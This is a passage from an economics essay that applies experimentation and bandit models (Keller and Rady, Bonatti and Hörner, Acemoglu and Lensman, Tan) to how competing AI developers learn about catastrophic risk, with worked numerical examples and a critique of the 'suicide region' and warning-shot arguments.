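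(r + Nλ)s / ((rh + Ns)λ).

Keller and Rady's charts use r = 1, s = 2, h = 8 and λ = 1, which give these cutoffs:

| Players | Highest belief in danger at which they use the risky option |
|---|---|
| One, unable to switch back after a breakdown | 25% |
| One | 40% |
| Two, cooperating | 50% |
| Ten, cooperating | 79% |

A lone player accepts a 40 percent chance of danger instead of 25 percent only because it can stop after a breakdown. A cooperating group accepts a higher chance because all its members learn from one member's breakdown.

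Players who decide separately test less than a cooperating group would. In the symmetric equilibrium for two players, both use only the risky option if they put the probability of danger below 33 percent. Between 33 and about 46 percent, each splits effort between the risky and safe options, and above that neither tests.

Part of the reason is free-riding, since each player would rather learn from the other's breakdowns than have its own. At a belief of 39 percent, a lone player would put all its effort into the risky option. Each of two players would put in only about 36 percent of its effort, so together they would test less than the lone player.

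A second player also encourages testing. Between 40 and 46 percent, a lone player would not test, but two players do. If one player tests and nothing goes wrong, the other becomes more optimistic and tests more, which benefits both.

A player who waits for another to test first can end up worse off than the one who tested. Keller and Rady also construct equilibria in which two players take turns testing. In the most unequal one, player A tests alone while danger seems most likely, and player B takes over once danger seems less likely. B ends up worse off because A then learns from B's testing for as long as possible.

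### Good news and bad news

In other models the news is good, meaning that a risky option produces occasional breakthroughs if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Players grow more pessimistic while they wait for a breakthrough, and they eventually stop testing if none arrives. If a single breakthrough settles the question, they stop at the same belief as a lone player would, however many of them there are. When the news is bad, players grow more optimistic as long as nothing breaks down, so once they start testing they continue until something does. If the technology is dangerous, a breakdown is therefore certain eventually.

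A technology race can produce both kinds of news. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) describes a model that combines them, in which the way a quiet period changes the belief in danger depends on which kind would arrive faster. Suppose a harmless technology would succeed at a rate of 0.3 a year, while a dangerous one would never succeed and would cause disaster at a rate of 0.2 a year. Two quiet years with one developer would then raise the belief in danger from 50 to 55 percent, because the lack of success is stronger evidence than the lack of a disaster. If a dangerous technology would succeed just as often as a harmless one, the lack of success would not be evidence about danger, and the original calculation would apply.

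### When players can't see who is testing

Rivals may not know what an AI company is testing internally. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies players who see each other's breakdowns but not each other's actions. A period without breakdowns can then mean either that the technology is safe or that nobody else has started using it.

The players' beliefs diverge even though they all see the same public record. After two quiet years with the original technology, which has a 50 percent prior and a hazard of 0.2, a developer might think its only rival is equally likely to have run it the whole time or not at all. The developer's belief in danger would then be 36 percent if it had run the technology itself and 46 percent if it had not.

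Players also choose their starting dates at random, because no pair of fixed dates satisfies both. A player does better to wait and learn from its rival if the rival is about to start testing, but to start now if the rival would wait a long time. With Keller and Rady's values and an initial belief of 37.5 percent, Bonatti and Hörner's formula gives each player an 11 percent chance of starting immediately and a 33 percent chance of starting at a random moment during the next 0.92 units of time. Otherwise, the player starts at the end of that period.

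Secrecy removes the encouraging effect, because a player's testing can't encourage others to test if they can't see it. Nobody starts if they believe the probability that the technology is dangerous is above 40 percent, compared with 46 percent when actions are visible. Adding players also no longer makes each of them better off.

Bonatti and Hörner therefore find that visible actions make players better off when the news is bad. They make players worse off when the news is good, because testing that produces no breakthrough discourages everyone else. In the bad-news case, visibility helps by getting players to test more, which is an improvement only because they test too little and survive their breakdowns. If a breakdown would be a global catastrophe, encouraging them to test more could be harmful.

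### When the first breakdown is the last

If running a technology destroys everything, its developers can no longer prevent the harm by stopping. This changes how much they can gain by running it to learn how dangerous it is, and how they respond to each other.

Suppose each developer earns 1 a year with its current technology and would earn 1.5 with a new one. If the new technology is dangerous, each developer running it causes a catastrophe at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a catastrophe ends everyone's earnings. The discount rate is 5 percent. For a developer with no rivals, keeping the current technology is worth 1/0.05 = 20. The new one is worth 1.5/0.05 = 30 if it is harmless and 1.5/0.25 = 6 if it is dangerous. The developer should therefore run the new technology if it believes the probability of danger is below 42 percent.

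Once this developer has started, it never has a reason to stop. Each year without a catastrophe makes it more confident, and a catastrophe would come too late to be a useful warning. It would make the same choice if it had to commit at the beginning, so what it learns from its own testing doesn't help it decide. In Keller and Rady's example, by contrast, being able to learn and stop raised a lone player's cutoff from 25 to 40 percent.

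Adding developers now makes the best joint policy more cautious, because each one adds to the hazard they all face. Two cooperating developers should run the technology only if they think the probability that it is dangerous is below 37.5 percent.

Competing developers do the opposite. If one is certain to run the technology, the other is better off joining immediately at any belief below 75 percent. A dangerous technology would probably end the second developer's earnings soon anyway, so that developer has less to lose by adding to the hazard. At a belief of 50 percent, each developer gets 20 if neither runs the technology and 16.7 if both do, but a developer that never joins while its rival runs it gets only 12. Both running it is therefore an equilibrium, although both would prefer that neither did. Neither running it is also an equilibrium. In Keller and Rady's model, by contrast, a rival's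 testing makes a player more cautious, because the player survives the rival's breakdowns and can learn from them.

A laggard can still gain by letting others go first if the new technology is only slightly better. Suppose it earns 1.1 a year instead of 1.5. A developer whose rival is already running it should wait until the probability it assigns to the technology being dangerous has fallen to 20 percent. If that probability starts at 50 percent, the fall takes almost seven years without a catastrophe. The laggard adds no hazard while it waits, but it is still exposed to its rival's, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 37 percent.

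A prize for finishing first gives the laggard more to lose from such a wait, since the leader may win before the laggard has learned enough. The prize affects the laggard in much the same way as a larger gain from the technology. In this example, raising the gain from 10 to 50 percent removes the wait.

### Learning while adoption is gradual

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may be dangerous. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Waiting is valuable because society becomes more confident that the technology is safe with each year without a disaster, and sectors that haven't switched can't get stuck with it.

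In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It traps half the sectors using the technology, and the damage is one to five times the output of a sector. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Adoption is slow, and for most sectors it is slower if the new technology grows faster:

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors should adopt after | Last sectors should adopt after |
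|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 18 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | 9 years | 59 years |

Faster growth leads the safest sectors to adopt the technology earlier. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, so the possible harm grows faster too. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less.

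Unregulated firms adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes on use can correct this if regulators know enough about each sector. A simpler policy is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage sectors decide for themselves when to adopt and bars the others from adopting until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind improves on leaving firms alone whenever every firm bears less than the full damage it causes.

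Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion about waiting depends heavily on where the information comes from. They assume that a disaster comes to light at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so society learns just as fast if nobody adopts it. This is plausible for misuse that researchers can notice early. Under an every-developer hazard, the evidence comes from running the technology, so ten years without a disaster would not change a 50 percent belief that it is dangerous if nobody ran it during that time. They leave learning through early adoption to future work.

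Their firms also don't race for a prize. No model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have rivals compete to finish first while learning an unknown hazard rate from experience. Gan's companies know the size of the hazard at each stage. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't know where the dangerous threshold lies, but they know the hazard rate at each level of technology, and no smaller accident can change their estimate of it. Keller and Rady cite older models of research races with learning, by Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) and by Besanko and Wu (2013), but the firms in those models learn from good news.

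### Does a shared loss cancel out?

Tan's claim that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy comes from a simple model. Two players compete to deploy a technology of value V, which is safe with probability π. The leader pays a cost I and, in the simplest version, takes the whole prize. A catastrophe costs each player D, whoever deployed. The payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

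follower: −(1 − π)D.

A player's expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether it leads or follows, so it prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π, regardless of D.

Suppose that I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200. A player would rather lead than follow if the technology is worth more than 12.5. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the value is above 62.5, and the two players together gain only if it is above 112.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region", where a player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. Raising D to 2,000 leaves the region's lower limit at 12.5 and raises its upper limit to 512.5.

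Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike first can preserve the peace, but in Tan's model of the AI race, a player that holds back only lets its rival deploy. Tan proposes making the leader liable for an unsafe deployment or giving the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a liability of 400 or a loser's share of 44 percent would make the players wait until deployment was worthwhile for both. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral for twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

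The algebra is correct, but it compares deploying with letting a rival deploy an equally safe system at the same moment. It leaves out the case where both players wait, even though safety improves with time in Tan's model. If waiting raised π from 0.8 to 0.9, each player's expected loss from catastrophe would fall by 20 when D is 200 and by 200 when D is 2,000. A larger catastrophe therefore gives both players more reason to want a joint delay, though neither can bring one about alone.

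The cancellation also fails if a player's own work changes the total risk. Tan allows for this when a player thinks its system is safer than its rival's. A larger catastrophe then makes that player more eager to deploy first, an effect Tan calls the "saviour premium". The same formula implies that a larger catastrophe makes a player less eager to deploy first if it thinks its own system is less safe.

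The additive model, in which the hazards are known, gives a more general test. The leader from the earlier example has a success rate of 0.50 a year and a hazard rate of 0.05, and it now faces a laggard with a success rate of 0.10. The laggard values its own safe victory at V, the leader's at 0 and a catastrophe at −D. If the laggard quits, the risk of catastrophe is 9.1 percent.

| Laggard's hazard rate per year | Risk if it stays | Effect of a larger D on the laggard |
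|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8.4% | More reason to stay |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | None |
| 0.05 | 14.3% | It quits if D is above 2.75 times V |
| 0.10 | 20% | It quits if D is above about 1.2 times V |

The loss cancels exactly only in the second row, where the laggard has the same hazard per unit of success as the leader and staying in the race doesn't change the risk. A laggard that adds to the risk has a reason to quit, which grows stronger as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan's result therefore fits the special case of equally safe rivals under winner-only risk, but it is a poor guide to a race in which a careless laggard adds a hazard of its own.

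### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster, such as a financial crash caused by a trading system or a power cut to hospitals, would not decisively slow the race. Some people expect such a "warning shot" to frighten developers into cooperating, but Tan says it would only raise the players' estimates of D, which do not affect their choice. If each player thought its own system was the safer one, a warning shot could even speed up the race. In Tan's view, it would help only if it led governments to impose liability or prize-sharing.

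But an accident is also evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, and that probability does not cancel out even in Tan's model. If such an accident lowered both players' estimates of π from 0.8 to 0.4, the value at which they would deploy would rise from 12.5 to 25.

In Keller and Rady's more general model, even a good technology sometimes breaks down. Suppose that small accidents happen at a rate of 0.05 a year with a harmless technology and 0.2 a year with one that could also cause a catastrophe. One small accident would then multiply the odds that the technology is dangerous by four, so someone who had put the probability of danger at 20 percent would raise it to 50 percent.

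In the example where the new technology earns 1.5 a year, a developer with no rivals has a cutoff of 42 percent, so it would stop at that point if it expected no further warnings. A developer whose rival was sure to continue has a cutoff of 75 percent, so it would continue too. Two developers could both stop if each trusted the other to stop. So Tan is right that a warning may not be enough to stop them when neither expects the other to stop, but a warning can make stopping together worthwhile where it wasn't before.

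The brief, partial pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 are limited evidence that accidents can slow developers down. They are also consistent with Tan's claim that a warning shot would not be decisive. The incidents that led to the pauses were much smaller than the disasters Tan has in mind, and a larger one might change beliefs or laws much more.
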